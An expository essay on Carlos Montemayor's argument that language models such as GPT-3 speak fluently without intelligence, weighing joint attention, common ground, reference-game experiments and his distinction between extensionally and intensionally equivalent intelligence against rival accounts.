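# Carlos Montemayor on language, intelligence and large language models

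## Turing's test, GPT-3 and Montemayor's question about language

Carlos Montemayor is a philosopher of mind and knowledge who argues that a machine can produce fluent language without being intelligent. In his view, people who talk to one another attend to the same things together as well as exchanging well-formed sentences, and they do so because they have needs that talking helps them meet. He made the argument in a short 2020 essay about GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text that can then answer questions and hold conversations. His article *Language and Intelligence* (2021) expands the essay into a fuller argument about what conversation requires, and his book *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on that argument to propose a way of making the aims of AI systems agree with human values.

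### Attention as the starting point

San Francisco State University lists Montemayor as professor and chair of philosophy. He is not the Mexican novelist Carlos Montemayor, who died in 2010. He grew up in Mexico City, earned a law degree and worked briefly as a lawyer on a constitutional reform concerning Indigenous peoples. In *Hard Problems and Then Some*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he says his outlook was shaped most by his doctoral years at Rutgers University, where he worked in the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

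Attention, in psychology and in Montemayor's use, is an agent's capacity to select what is relevant to its needs and ignore the rest. A driver looking for a street name, for example, notices the signs and ignores the shop windows. Montemayor distinguishes attention from phenomenal consciousness, the subjective experience of feeling or perceiving something. One of his reasons is that basic kinds of attention, such as attention to places and objects, go back to the Cambrian explosion. Anyone who equates attention with experience therefore has to say that every animal that navigates or hunts has experiences. Montemayor told Marshall that he finds this highly speculative, whereas researchers have verified that many species can attend. The distinction lets him ask whether a machine attends without first settling whether it feels anything.

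With the philosopher Abrol Fairweather, he built a theory of knowledge on the same capacity in *Knowledge, Dexterity, and Attention* (2017). Mohan Matthen's review of the book gives the example of a technician who looks at a urine sample under a microscope and reports a high level of red blood cells. Whether she knows that the patient has blood in the urine could depend on how carefully she examined this sample, or on whether she is a competent technician acting on her competence. Fairweather and Montemayor start from the competence and explain it by how a person pays attention. A skilled person keeps track of the relevant facts and only those, often automatically. She can do this because her needs and interests determine which of the countless facts in front of her she can ignore.

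Montemayor and Garrett Mindt applied this idea to machines in a 2020 paper, "A Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence". When Marshall asked about the roadmap, Montemayor distinguished tools for knowledge from producers of knowledge. He said an AI system remains a tool as long as it has no motivation to find anything out and no attention to guide the search. He allowed that a future system might become a producer of knowledge.

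### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed conversation as the test of machine intelligence in a 1950 paper. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden parties, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. If interrogators could not reliably tell them apart, Turing saw no good reason to call the person intelligent but not the machine. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that Turing's threshold was for the average interrogator to have less than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. They add that GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, had met this threshold by 2023.

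Written conversation suits this purpose for two reasons. First, it hides the body, which Turing thought irrelevant. Montemayor credits him with first articulating the view that a machine of any material could be intelligent by computing information much as a human mind does. Second, an interrogator can raise any subject, so designers cannot prepare a machine for just one narrow task, as they can a chess program.

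In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block challenged the idea that behaviour is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine whose makers had written down in advance a good reply to anything an interrogator might say. It would converse like an adult while only looking things up. Millière and Buckner write that most philosophers agree such a machine would not be intelligent, so judging whether a system is intelligent requires asking how it produces its behaviour. Montemayor's objection goes further than Block's. It would still apply to a machine that composed every reply afresh, because he finds no speaker with needs and aims behind the replies.

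### GPT-3

For decades the imitation game was mostly a thought experiment, but GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, made it feel practical. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, describe a network with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI trained it on text from the web, books and Wikipedia, about 570 gigabytes according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Its only training task was to predict what comes next in a stretch of text.

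People were surprised by how many other abilities came with that skill. A user could describe a new task in ordinary words and add a few worked examples, and GPT-3 would often do it correctly with no change to its parameters. On a set of trivia questions it scored 64.3 per cent with instructions alone and 71.2 per cent after seeing a batch of examples, which equalled or beat systems trained specially for the test under the same conditions. It could unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word in a sentence after one definition. It did badly at other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

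Brown and colleagues also found that human evaluators had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from ones written by people. *Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a later experiment in which researchers adapted GPT-3 to write like the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett's work frequently mistook the model's paragraphs for his.

Montemayor mentions some of GPT-3's blunders, which look dated now, but his argument does not depend on them. He writes in the 2023 book that even if a system's results exactly matched human ones, that match alone would not mean it was paying attention.

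### Why talking to GPT-3 felt "eerie"

In July 2020 the philosophy news site Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a symposium of nine short pieces edited by Annette Zimmermann. Montemayor's contribution, also called "Language and Intelligence", opens by calling interaction with GPT-3 "eerie". When people talk, he writes, they readily recognise a particular speaker, the social weight of the speaker's choice of words, and what the speaker is trying to communicate. GPT-3 produced words without a speaker, social weight or intended meaning behind them.

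Montemayor takes Turing seriously. He asks why anyone should think a machine that answers questions accurately, and not by luck, is no more intelligent than a toaster. He suspects that some of the resistance comes from human-centredness, the same aversion people have to the idea of intelligence in animals or aliens. His own doubt starts from the question of what language is for. Part of its purpose is to encode information systematically. But language also serves needs to represent the surroundings correctly, and only agents who live in those surroundings have such needs and care whether they meet them. Among several agents, language depends on joint attention.

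Montemayor uses that term and two related ones throughout his work on the subject, and a simple example can explain all three. Leila and Tom are cooking when a pan starts to smoke. Leila looks at the pan, sees that Tom is looking at it too, and says, "The window." Tom opens it.

Leila and Tom are in joint attention because they attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. Their common ground is what they take themselves to share and rely on to understand each other: that smoke sets off the alarm, that the window opens, that Tom is standing next to it. Leila's communicative intention is to get Tom to open the window by having him recognise that she wants him to. If she had faked a cough and hoped he would open it for his own reasons, she might have got the window open without communicating any such intention. Her two words convey almost none of this by themselves, and Tom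 understands them because of the pan, the look and what they both already know.

These ideas predate Montemayor. The references of his 2021 article include Herbert Clark's *Using Language* and Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's *Relevance*, two standard works on how speakers and hearers understand each other. He adds the claim that attention is the basis of the rest. In the essay, he argues that animals already relied on attention to communicate and that it underlies their trust in one another.

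Montemayor thinks trust was missing when people used GPT-3. We value talking to a human being because we can rely on shared background and the other person's good faith. Without these, he writes, the model's output feels "unnatural and potentially manipulative". Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a good example elsewhere in Zimmermann's symposium. When GPT-3 was given an opening line from "Sarah", who likes science, it continued as Sarah and praised science. When the line came from "Bob", who thinks science is nonsense, it continued as Bob and disparaged science. There was no person behind either reply whose real opinion of science a user could ask for.

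The eeriness is weak evidence. Much of it probably comes from knowing that one is typing to a machine, and the evaluators who could not pick out GPT-3's news articles evidently had no uncanny feeling to guide them. Any weight the essay has must come from its claims about what language is for.

Montemayor ends by suggesting that machines may make us uneasy partly because of what we have done to our own conversations. Online, people have grown used to strangers, anonymity and replies that arrive hours later. Such talk has lost the care that goes with attending to something together at the same moment, and biases make the misunderstandings worse. This is a fair observation, but it creates a problem for his argument. People who talk past each other on social media are still intelligent and still using language, so the absence of joint attention from a particular exchange cannot show that a participant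 lacks intelligence. He needs the stronger claim that GPT-3 lacks the capacity for joint attention altogether.

### Two things called attention

The essay says that AI will go on producing biased and odd results "until attention features prominently in AI design". This might have puzzled anyone who knew how GPT-3 worked. GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 in "Attention Is All You Need". The central operation in a transformer is called self-attention, which the essay never mentions.

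Self-attention is a calculation that weights parts of the input by their relevance to one another. To process "Ana put the glass on the table and drank from it", for example, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. At the word "it", the model computes a score for every token so far. To score "glass", it derives one list of numbers from "it" and another from "glass", multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. It converts all the scores into weights that sum to one, so that "glass" might get 0.7, "table" 0.1 and the other tokens the rest. The model then blends information from all these tokens in proportion to their weights and uses the blend to update its numbers for "it", which now reflect that "it" is probably the glass. GPT-3 runs 96 of these calculations side by side in each of its 96 layers.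 Training, not a programmer, sets the scoring rule, adjusting it in whatever direction improves the prediction of the next token.

The transformer resembles the driver looking for a street sign in that both treat some items as more relevant than others. But things are relevant to the driver because he needs to get somewhere. In the transformer, an item is relevant to the extent that it helps predict text, and nothing bad happens to the model if the prediction fails.

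In the 2023 book Montemayor takes up the puzzle directly, drawing on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In a 2021 paper on why AI is harder than people think, Mitchell warned against "wishful mnemonics", where researchers name a piece of software after a mental capacity and then come to assume that the software has it. Montemayor counts "attention", "knowledge" and "intelligence" among these suspect labels, and he objects to inferring a psychological capacity from the name. He still calls the way GPT-3 selects from text "attention-like", accepts that findings about biological attention inspired the design, and thinks that engineers who borrow from the psychology of attention are going in the right direction.

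Mitchell's warning is sound, but it supports only part of Montemayor's argument. A shared word doesn't show whether two things are the same or different. Montemayor has to add that real attention serves an agent's own needs to get from "we should not assume that transformers attend" to "transformers do not attend". Someone who defined attention by selection alone could say that transformers have a minimal form of it. Others treat the matter as open to experiment. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, hold that the largest models have begun to show signs of observing and controlling their own attention. Even if they are right, Montemayor could reply that control that serves no need is still not what psychologists study in animals and people.

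### Chalmers on the same system

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University best known for his work on consciousness, reached a different verdict on GPT-3 in Zimmermann's symposium. He was struck by its range. Mitchell had tried it on letter puzzles (if *abc* goes to *abd*, what does *iijjkk* go to?), and it did reasonably well, answering *iijjll*, though nobody had built it to solve them. A program that Mitchell had spent years writing for these puzzles did better, but it could do little else. Chalmers was initially inclined to grant GPT-3 at least a weak form of intelligence, if intelligence is measured by behaviour.

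His view of agency was close to Montemayor's. He thought GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, which fits Askell's Sarah and Bob. He also doubted whether a system could understand words it never connects to perception and action.

Chalmers and Montemayor describe GPT-3 in much the same way but disagree about what follows. Chalmers treats its intelligence, consciousness, agency and understanding as separate questions, so one can call it intelligent while denying that it is an agent. Montemayor thinks that if it is not an agent, it is not intelligent. More conversation with GPT-3 would not have settled this, because they did not disagree about what it could say.

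Chalmers also raised the possibility that GPT-3 is an engine that people put inside other systems to drive them, in which case we should perhaps examine those systems for agency. Montemayor's essay does not consider this possibility.

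## Why fluent answers are not yet conversation

Chalmers agreed that GPT-3 was not much of an agent. To get from there to the claim that it was not intelligent, Montemayor needs an account of what it takes to hold a conversation, and he gives one in *Language and Intelligence*. As a list of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Conversational intelligence requires communicative intentions and the motivation to communicate.
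2. Speakers form these intentions, and recognise one another's, through joint attention, which makes their common ground salient.
3. Joint attention is something agents do together, and nobody can do it alone.
4. GPT-3 responds by picking out patterns in text and takes no part in joint attention.

Montemayor concludes that GPT-3 is clever automation and lacks linguistic intelligence.

His own wording is more cautious than the list. He writes that speakers never "merely" respond algorithmically, which allows for the pattern-matching people do when, for example, they answer "fine, thanks" without thinking. He also writes that shared intentions and motivations "seem" to be absent from systems like GPT-3.

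The argument works only if joint attention is necessary for forming and recognising intentions. If it is just the way humans happen to do this, a machine might do it by other means, as a bat finds a moth by echolocation instead of sight.

### What the argument owes to Clark and to Sperber and Wilson

Clark, a psychologist, treats talking as something two people do together, like carrying a table downstairs. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) follow him and count something as common ground only if everyone in the conversation believes it, knows the others believe it, and treats it as a basis for what to do next.

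People add to their common ground through what Clark calls grounding. One person puts something forward and looks for evidence that the other has understood it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists acknowledgements, a relevant next turn and continued attention as such evidence. They continue until they understand each other well enough for their purpose, and an air traffic controller needs more certainty than someone chatting in a checkout queue. A sentence does not enter the common ground until someone takes it up. Montemayor makes a very similar claim, that speakers can make common ground salient only jointly.

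Sperber and Wilson start from the problem of how a hearer works out what a speaker means. When Leila said "The window" in the smoky kitchen, she could have been commenting on the dirt or the draught. On their theory, a speaker who openly claims someone's attention gives that person reason to expect something worth the effort of working out. The hearer tries the interpretations that come to mind most easily and stops at the first that meets this expectation. With a pan smoking, Tom thinks of opening the window before he thinks of cleaning it. Leila can rely on two words because she can predict what will stand out to him.

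The two theories differ over how much people in a conversation must share. Sperber and Wilson doubted that speakers need strictly mutual knowledge, in which I know that you know that I know, and so on. They required only that certain facts be evident to both people, and that this itself be evident to both. Montemayor combines Clark's common ground with Sperber and Wilson's interest in what stands out, which he traces to attention and needs.

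### The same answer from a flatmate and a model

An invented example, not one of Montemayor's, shows what he thinks is missing. Ines has made soup and wants to go to bed. She texts her flatmate Joel, who is in the next room, to ask whether she can leave the soup out overnight. He replies, "No, put it in the fridge." She asks a language model the same question and gets the same correct answer, word for word.

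Joel knows which soup she means because they both had some at dinner, and he knows that she knows this. He also knows that the fridge is full and that she will take his answer as permission to move his beer. The model's reply is correct because it holds for nearly any soup in any kitchen. On Montemayor's account, the model does not share the aim of keeping this soup fit to eat. Montemayor writes in the 2023 book that such a system may give answers that match "very well what a speaker should say", yet we cannot interact with it "in a jointly purposeful way".

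Some of Joel's advantages are easy to take away. If the model had a photograph of the kitchen and a record of earlier chats, and could ask how long the soup has been standing, it might well give the better advice. But it still wouldn't have Joel's reason to care about the answer, which is that he is going to eat the soup.

### Conversation, reading and learning to talk

Few people who study conversation would deny that it requires communicative intentions. A recorded station announcement informs passengers, but nobody converses with it. But people also use language outside conversation. Someone who spots a contradiction in a contract shows linguistic intelligence without talking to anyone, and language models can do this too. Montemayor's premises concern only conversation, so they don't support a conclusion about linguistic intelligence in general.

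Reading raises a harder problem, because a cook who follows an eighteenth-century recipe understands its author but cannot be in joint attention with someone who died two centuries ago. Montemayor could reply that reading depends on earlier joint attention, since children learn what words are for by attending to things with adults, and later, as readers, treat an absent author as the same kind of partner.

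That is plausible, but it makes joint attention part of how a person learned to understand rather than a condition of each act of understanding. GPT-3 is indirectly linked to that kind of learning, because the people who wrote its training text learned to talk in the ordinary way. Montemayor himself points out that its answers depend on text people wrote to serve their own needs. So he has to explain why this indirect link isn't enough. His best answer is probably that the cook has personally taken part in joint attention and could do so again.

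Clark's theory suggests another way to handle the recipe. He separates common ground that people build through shared experience from common ground they have as members of the same community. Two doctors who have never met can each assume that the other knows where the liver is. A recipe relies on the communal kind. A model trained on a community's writing has a great deal of the relevant information, but it is less clear whether the model shares that information in Clark's sense, because sharing requires each party to assume that the other has it.

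The claim that joint attention is collective fits what people do when they can see the same scene. *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (2025) describes how partners in the two-player puzzle video game *Portal 2* use gaze, movement and objects, as well as speech, to establish what they both understand. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues from psychology that lifelike AI systems have cleverly avoided the problem of reasoning together with a partner, a view close to Montemayor's.

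But if joint attention belongs to a pair, a failed exchange between a person and a machine doesn't by itself show which of them was incapable of it. Two people with no common language also fail to converse, though each can converse with people who speak their own.

### Images, memory and clarifying questions

The premise that GPT-3 takes no part in joint attention was easy to accept in 2021, because GPT-3 received only text and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. By 2026, language models can take in pictures, keep records of past exchanges, use other software and ask questions. Some of this looks like what people use to build common ground.

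Memory is one example. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a system that keeps separate lists of the names that partners in a naming game have settled on, are still negotiating and have ruled out. The paper claims only that some machine counterpart to human bookkeeping is valuable, which seems right. The lists record what the partners agreed, but common ground in Clark's sense also requires each partner to count on the other to remember it.

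Clarifying questions are harder to interpret. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models checked for understanding far less often than people and tended to carry on as if common ground already existed. But asking more often does not solve the problem. In an experiment by Zeng, Li and colleagues, reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), a model instructed to confirm when necessary did so constantly, and in some sessions it ended every turn with a confirmation question. People ask when something is unclear, which takes skill to notice.

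### What reference games measure

Zeng and colleagues used a reference game, a method that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs made famous in 1986. One player, the director, describes pictures that have no obvious names, and the other, the matcher, has to pick them out. People's descriptions get shorter over repeated rounds, so "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of temporary agreement between partners a conceptual pact, and they take it as a sign that the pair is building on common ground.

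In this version the pictures showed baskets. The director described 12 of them in order, and the matcher chose from those 12 and four extras. Eighty-nine pairs played four rounds each, with people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every combination of roles. Accuracy for pairs of people rose from 80 per cent to over 90 per cent, and they used fewer words each round. Accuracy for pairs of models fell from 92 per cent to 77 per cent, and they stayed wordy. When the model directed and a person matched, accuracy began at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round.

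Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no hint of an ability to build common ground. Their data don't fully support this. Some of the decline came from the model describing baskets in the wrong order, which is a failure to keep track of a list. They had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep the conversation quick. In a few follow-up games with reasoning on, pairs of models scored between 83 and 100 per cent in every round. The researchers count this against the models because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 of 12 baskets right has little or no room to improve. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the models' descriptions did not get shorter.

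*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result, using GPT-5 and tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Partners took turns describing ten figures over 50 rounds, so each figure came up five times. After every round, both partners learned which figure the describer had meant and which one the other partner had chosen.

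| Pair | Correct, first to last block of ten rounds | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 by the end |

The GPT-5 pairs scored low at first and improved as the game went on, so they were evidently using its history. If they had succeeded only because two copies describe things alike, they should have done well from the beginning. The same model did much worse with people. Jones and colleagues then told it to use short, vivid comparisons, as people do. Its messages became as short as people's, but accuracy in the mixed pairs still lagged. Even so, 59 per cent of the people who played with this version took it for a human being, a rate no different from guessing.

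Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether models describe things alike because they have adapted to each other or because they would have used those words with anyone. They spliced together rounds from two different pairs describing the same shape at a similar stage of the game. Both speakers in a spliced pair had described the shape before, but not to each other. Among humans, the odds of shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in spliced ones. For GPT-5, the splicing made no reliable difference, and about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording either way.

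This is a good design, and it shows that shared wording alone is no evidence of adaptation in a model. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 cannot adapt. GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and the task did not reward brevity. Two descriptions that long will nearly always share some wording. GPT-5 also had fewer chances to adapt. The researchers ended a game whenever a model gave away a shape's label, so a typical shape came up fewer than two times per game, compared with almost four for people.

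Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues supplied that reward in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025). They had a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3, generate several descriptions of each picture in simulated games, then trained it to prefer the shortest one that worked. In later games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41 per cent shorter over the course of a game, while its partners' success rose by about 15 per cent. When they trained the model for success alone, its messages grew longer.

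These games test whether a model uses what it has shared with a particular partner. They measure accuracy, length and repeated words, which are outward signs of joint attention rather than joint attention itself. High scores would not refute Montemayor, who holds that matching human results is not enough, and low scores only weakly support him, since different training can raise them. GPT-5 seems to use what it has shared with a copy of itself but does so poorly with people, so "takes no part" is too absolute a description.

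The human side of these experiments may be a bigger problem for Montemayor. Jones and colleagues point out that the model pairs may have succeeded because the models have some capacity to keep track of what a partner has in mind, or because forming conventions never required that capacity, in people or machines. Some psychologists explain much of the convergence between human speakers by simpler processes such as priming, in which a word someone has just heard comes to mind more easily. If they are right, joint attention matters less in ordinary talk than Montemayor's argument assumes.

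### Two other accounts of language and intelligence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2023) divides linguistic ability into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and regularities, such as knowing that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, general knowledge and social understanding.

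Mahowald and colleagues base the division between formal and functional competence on evidence about the human brain. A network of brain areas responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, follow logical arguments or think about what someone else believes. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all their language, can sometimes still play chess, do sums and handle complex social situations. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time to be close to human level in formal competence in English and patchy in functional competence. Much of the second judgment is now out of date because later models do better, particularly on reasoning, but the distinction doesn't depend on that judgment.

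Mahowald and colleagues warn against concluding that a system must be bad at language because it is bad at thinking. Montemayor does not make this mistake. He holds that GPT-3 cannot attend, but he accepts that its answers often read like a competent speaker's. He disagrees with Mahowald and colleagues about functional competence. They assess it by how well a system performs, so a model could in principle acquire all of it. Montemayor would still ask whether anyone was using the language for a purpose of their own.

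Montemayor thinks language depends on capacities that agents already have, above all attention. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue nearly the reverse, that learning a language may itself produce much of what we call intelligence. A vocabulary stores abstractions that earlier generations worked out, and learning these is far easier than inventing them. Their clearest example is number words. People without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers. A network that becomes good enough at predicting text picks up many of these abstractions, along with a good deal about the world they describe.

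Lupyan and colleagues reject the formal–functional division as a description of language models. They argue that finding separate circuits for grammar and medical diagnosis would not show that a model's skill at diagnosis is independent of language. They also read the human evidence differently, citing work in which people with aphasia did worse on reasoning tasks that use no words. The two papers do agree that people who lose language as adults keep much of their understanding of other people, which fits Montemayor's view that the social capacities behind conversation are distinct from command of words. But Lupyan and colleagues add that deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble working out what others think, so language may help those capacities develop.

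Lupyan and colleagues challenge Montemayor most directly on pragmatic inference, the step from what someone's words mean to what the person means by them. They report that this ability emerges in models through exposure to text, whereas many researchers had thought a learner needed it before learning a language. If they are right, a system can acquire at least part of what Sperber and Wilson described without ever having shared attention with anyone.

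Montemayor can accept this and still say that the model has learned to work out intentions without having any of its own. He and Lupyan's group also agree that language is a collective achievement. Lupyan's group thinks most of the collective work is done before a learner arrives, and the learner gets the results through vocabulary. Montemayor thinks speakers have to do some of that work again in every conversation.

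## Whether language models are intelligent agents

The premises about joint attention cover only conversation, and a system that is very bad at conversation could still be intelligent in other ways. In his 2023 book, Montemayor defines intelligence more broadly, as the autonomous satisfaction of representational and cognitive needs. On this definition, an agent is intelligent only if it satisfies its needs because of its own abilities, and the more needs it has, the more intelligent it has to be.

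A cognitive need is one that an agent must satisfy to maintain its well-being and develop its capacities. Some of these needs are representational. An animal has to recognise objects, find its way around and make decisions on very little information. People also have rational needs, such as the need to give one another consistent reasons for what they do.

Attention makes it possible to meet these needs. It lets an agent start a search at the right moment, focus on what matters, ignore the rest and stop when the result is good enough. In Montemayor's example, a shopper choosing fruit compares colour and gloss while also keeping track, mostly without noticing, of the time, the rest of her shopping list and what she is cooking for dinner. Her search for fruit is part of a larger plan that serves her needs.

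### Tree ferns and coffee

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed many definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned it into a formula, which covers every environment that a computer could generate. The total reward the agent can expect to collect in each environment is multiplied by 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and the results are added up. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent needs to do well in many different ones to score highly.

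Montemayor objects that tree ferns have thrived in difficult environments for far longer than humans. He grants them minimal autonomy because they look after themselves, but they seem to have biological needs and no cognitive ones. He admits this is controversial. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes rapid growth in research into cognition in plants, bacteria and slime moulds.

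The fern example is a better objection to Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition than to their formula. Few of the environments in the formula's sum resemble a damp forest, and a fern can adapt very little to the others, so it would score badly. Montemayor's stronger objection is that the formula takes the reward as given. It measures how well an agent pursues a goal, regardless of whose goal it is. He accepts that a formal measure may be necessary for defining intelligence but denies that it is sufficient.

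Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, calls people intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives, and he applies the same standard to machines. Montemayor likes that this standard is testable and does not depend on consciousness, but he thinks it leaves out how an agent's goals fit together. For example, a machine told to fetch coffee immediately might crash into the coffee shop. It would reliably do the one thing it was told to do without being sensitive to anything else that mattered.

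Russell could fairly reply that a machine that wrecks the shop has defeated most of its owner's objectives, only one of which was in the instruction. Badly specified objectives are a central concern of his book. His disagreement with Montemayor is about where objectives come from. Montemayor thinks an intelligent agent needs to find good problems as well as solve them, and a machine that works only on the problems people set it does not find its own.

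### Two systems with the same answers

Montemayor borrows a distinction from logic to classify AI systems. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" have roughly the same extension (the animals they apply to) but different intensions (meanings). He uses "extensionally equivalent intelligence" (EEI) for a system that matches or beats human results without needs or motivations of its own. "Intensionally equivalent intelligence" (IEI) gets its results as humans do, by attending to what its own needs make relevant, so two systems with the same success rate can belong to different classes.

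Montemayor places GPT-3, and all the AI of its time, at best in the first class. They may fall short even of that class, because in his view no system yet matched human results in every respect. GPT-3's answers don't serve any needs of its own, and people choose its problems for it. He also doubts that it has stable representations of anything. He adds that imitating the brain's processes would not be enough to move a system into the second class, because those processes would still have to serve an agent's motivations and needs.

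Montemayor uses an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of the AI methods of the time, to show what he thinks language models lack. They asked Google when the first bridge was built. The top result was a passage about the first iron bridge, built in Telford in 1779, but the first bridges were built thousands of years earlier. The search engine had matched "first" and "bridge" but had not screened out "iron". Montemayor says that even a correct answer would have been an accident. Google's search engine was not a language model, but he thought GPT-3 had the same problem.

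A stopped clock is right twice a day by accident. Someone who knows when people first built bridges is right because of an ability that also covers related questions, so she would notice if the question changed to the first iron bridge. Researchers can test whether a system has this kind of ability by asking it the same question several times and in slightly different forms, because a system that was right only by luck will soon give a wrong answer.

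Montemayor doesn't think this kind of reliability is enough, since a pocket calculator has it too. He also requires that an agent succeed by using its abilities to satisfy its own needs. The bridge example doesn't support this requirement. It shows a system failing to represent what a question is about, and a system could become much better at representing this without acquiring any needs.

### Attention without experience

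Montemayor requires a lot of a machine, but he does not require it to feel anything, because he separates attention from phenomenal consciousness. He calls this the consciousness and attention dissociation. An experienced driver, for example, brakes, steers and checks the mirrors without being aware of most of it. She still does these things, and is responsible for them, because they are part of her plan to get somewhere. Whether experience can also occur without attention is more disputed, but his argument does not depend on it.

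He also argues that experience alone cannot give anyone an ability. A person can feel certain that they can hit a home run and still be unable to. Reasoning and knowing are abilities too, so on his view they depend on attention and do not require phenomenal consciousness. A machine that really attended could therefore be an epistemic agent, using its own capacities to gain knowledge, even if it had no experiences. He does not extend this conclusion to moral agency.

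The example of the driver gives Montemayor weaker evidence than he needs. Her unconscious routines serve a plan she is aware of, and she is a conscious being throughout. Her ability to pay attention without noticing it does not establish that something that was never conscious could have attention.

Still, this view is much more permissive than John Searle's. In a 1980 thought experiment, Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce replies in Chinese. They take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself produce understanding.

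Montemayor could agree with Searle that nobody in the Chinese room understands the questions, but for a different reason. The man in the room attends closely, but only to shapes and rules. If he is answering a question about where to find good dumplings, his hunger doesn't affect his reply. Suppose the program instead controlled a robot that had to find its own power and maintain itself. Searle considered a robot and said that its cameras would only supply more symbols to manipulate. Montemayor would have to find out whether the robot had needs and whether it attended to what those needs made relevant.

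### Trained goals and evolved needs

Montemayor largely builds autonomy into his definition, since he says that genuine AI would be autonomous by definition. His reason is that cells, plants and ordinary machines all process information, so something else has to separate minds from machinery. Self-reliance is a reasonable candidate, but not the only one. Chalmers was inclined to grant GPT-3 a weak form of intelligence while doubting that it was an agent.

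It also seems odd to judge whether work is intelligent by whose purpose it serves. A conscripted codebreaker solves problems the army has chosen, for the army's purposes, and nobody would call her solutions unintelligent for that reason. Montemayor can reply that she has needs of her own and learned to think while meeting them. That is a good reason to call her an intelligent agent, but it gives us little reason to deny that the same solution would show intelligence if a machine produced it.

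His treatment of goals raises a similar difficulty. Training can make a model pursue a result persistently, but Montemayor does not count this as the model's own motivation, because its aims come entirely from us. Yet evolution gave people hunger and curiosity, and parents and teachers supplied many of their other aims. The origin of an aim therefore cannot settle whether it is one's own, and elsewhere in the book he does not insist that it does. He allows that a machine's need for maintenance could play the part that biological needs play in animals.

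A better way to distinguish agents from other systems is by how failure affects them. People train a guide dog to stop at kerbs, so the goal originally came from them. But the dog also needs food, company and safety from traffic, and meeting those needs depends partly on stopping at kerbs. People also train language models to give good answers, but a model has no needs of its own that depend on giving them.

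This version of the account is more plausible, but it raises some odd cases. One is an AI agent that has to earn the money for its own computing power and shuts down if it fails. Montemayor ties needs to well-being, so whether the agent needs the money depends on what well-being is. One might say that nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing. Then the agent has no needs, but no other machine without feelings could have them either, and his unconscious epistemic agent becomes impossible. If well-being instead only means functioning properly, which is presumably how a fern can have needs, it is hard to see why the self-funding agent should not have them too. Montemayor needs an account of well-being that falls between these two, and his definition does not supply one.

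### Telling the two kinds apart

Montemayor argues that observers could tell an EEI system from an IEI system even if the two behaved alike, because reliability and cognitive integration can both be measured objectively, including when an agent's motivations are unconscious. Integration means that an agent's abilities, goals and actions inform one another, which they did not do in the coffee machine.

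Reliability and integration can both be measured, but neither measurement settles the question. An EEI system is by definition at least as reliable as a person. Researchers could test integration by checking whether a system drops a task when something more urgent comes up, or whether news about one goal changes how it pursues another. The coffee machine would fail this test, but a good enough imitation of integration would pass. Montemayor himself observes that identical behaviour can come from quite different needs and motivations.

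Evidence about whether a system has needs would have to be more direct than a test score. It would help to know whether the system starts inquiries without being given a task, and whether damage to its own functioning changes what it treats as relevant. Studies of its internal workings might show whether one lasting set of priorities guides its choices or whether each prompt sets up a new one. None of this would be conclusive, since people could train a system to imitate the behaviour.

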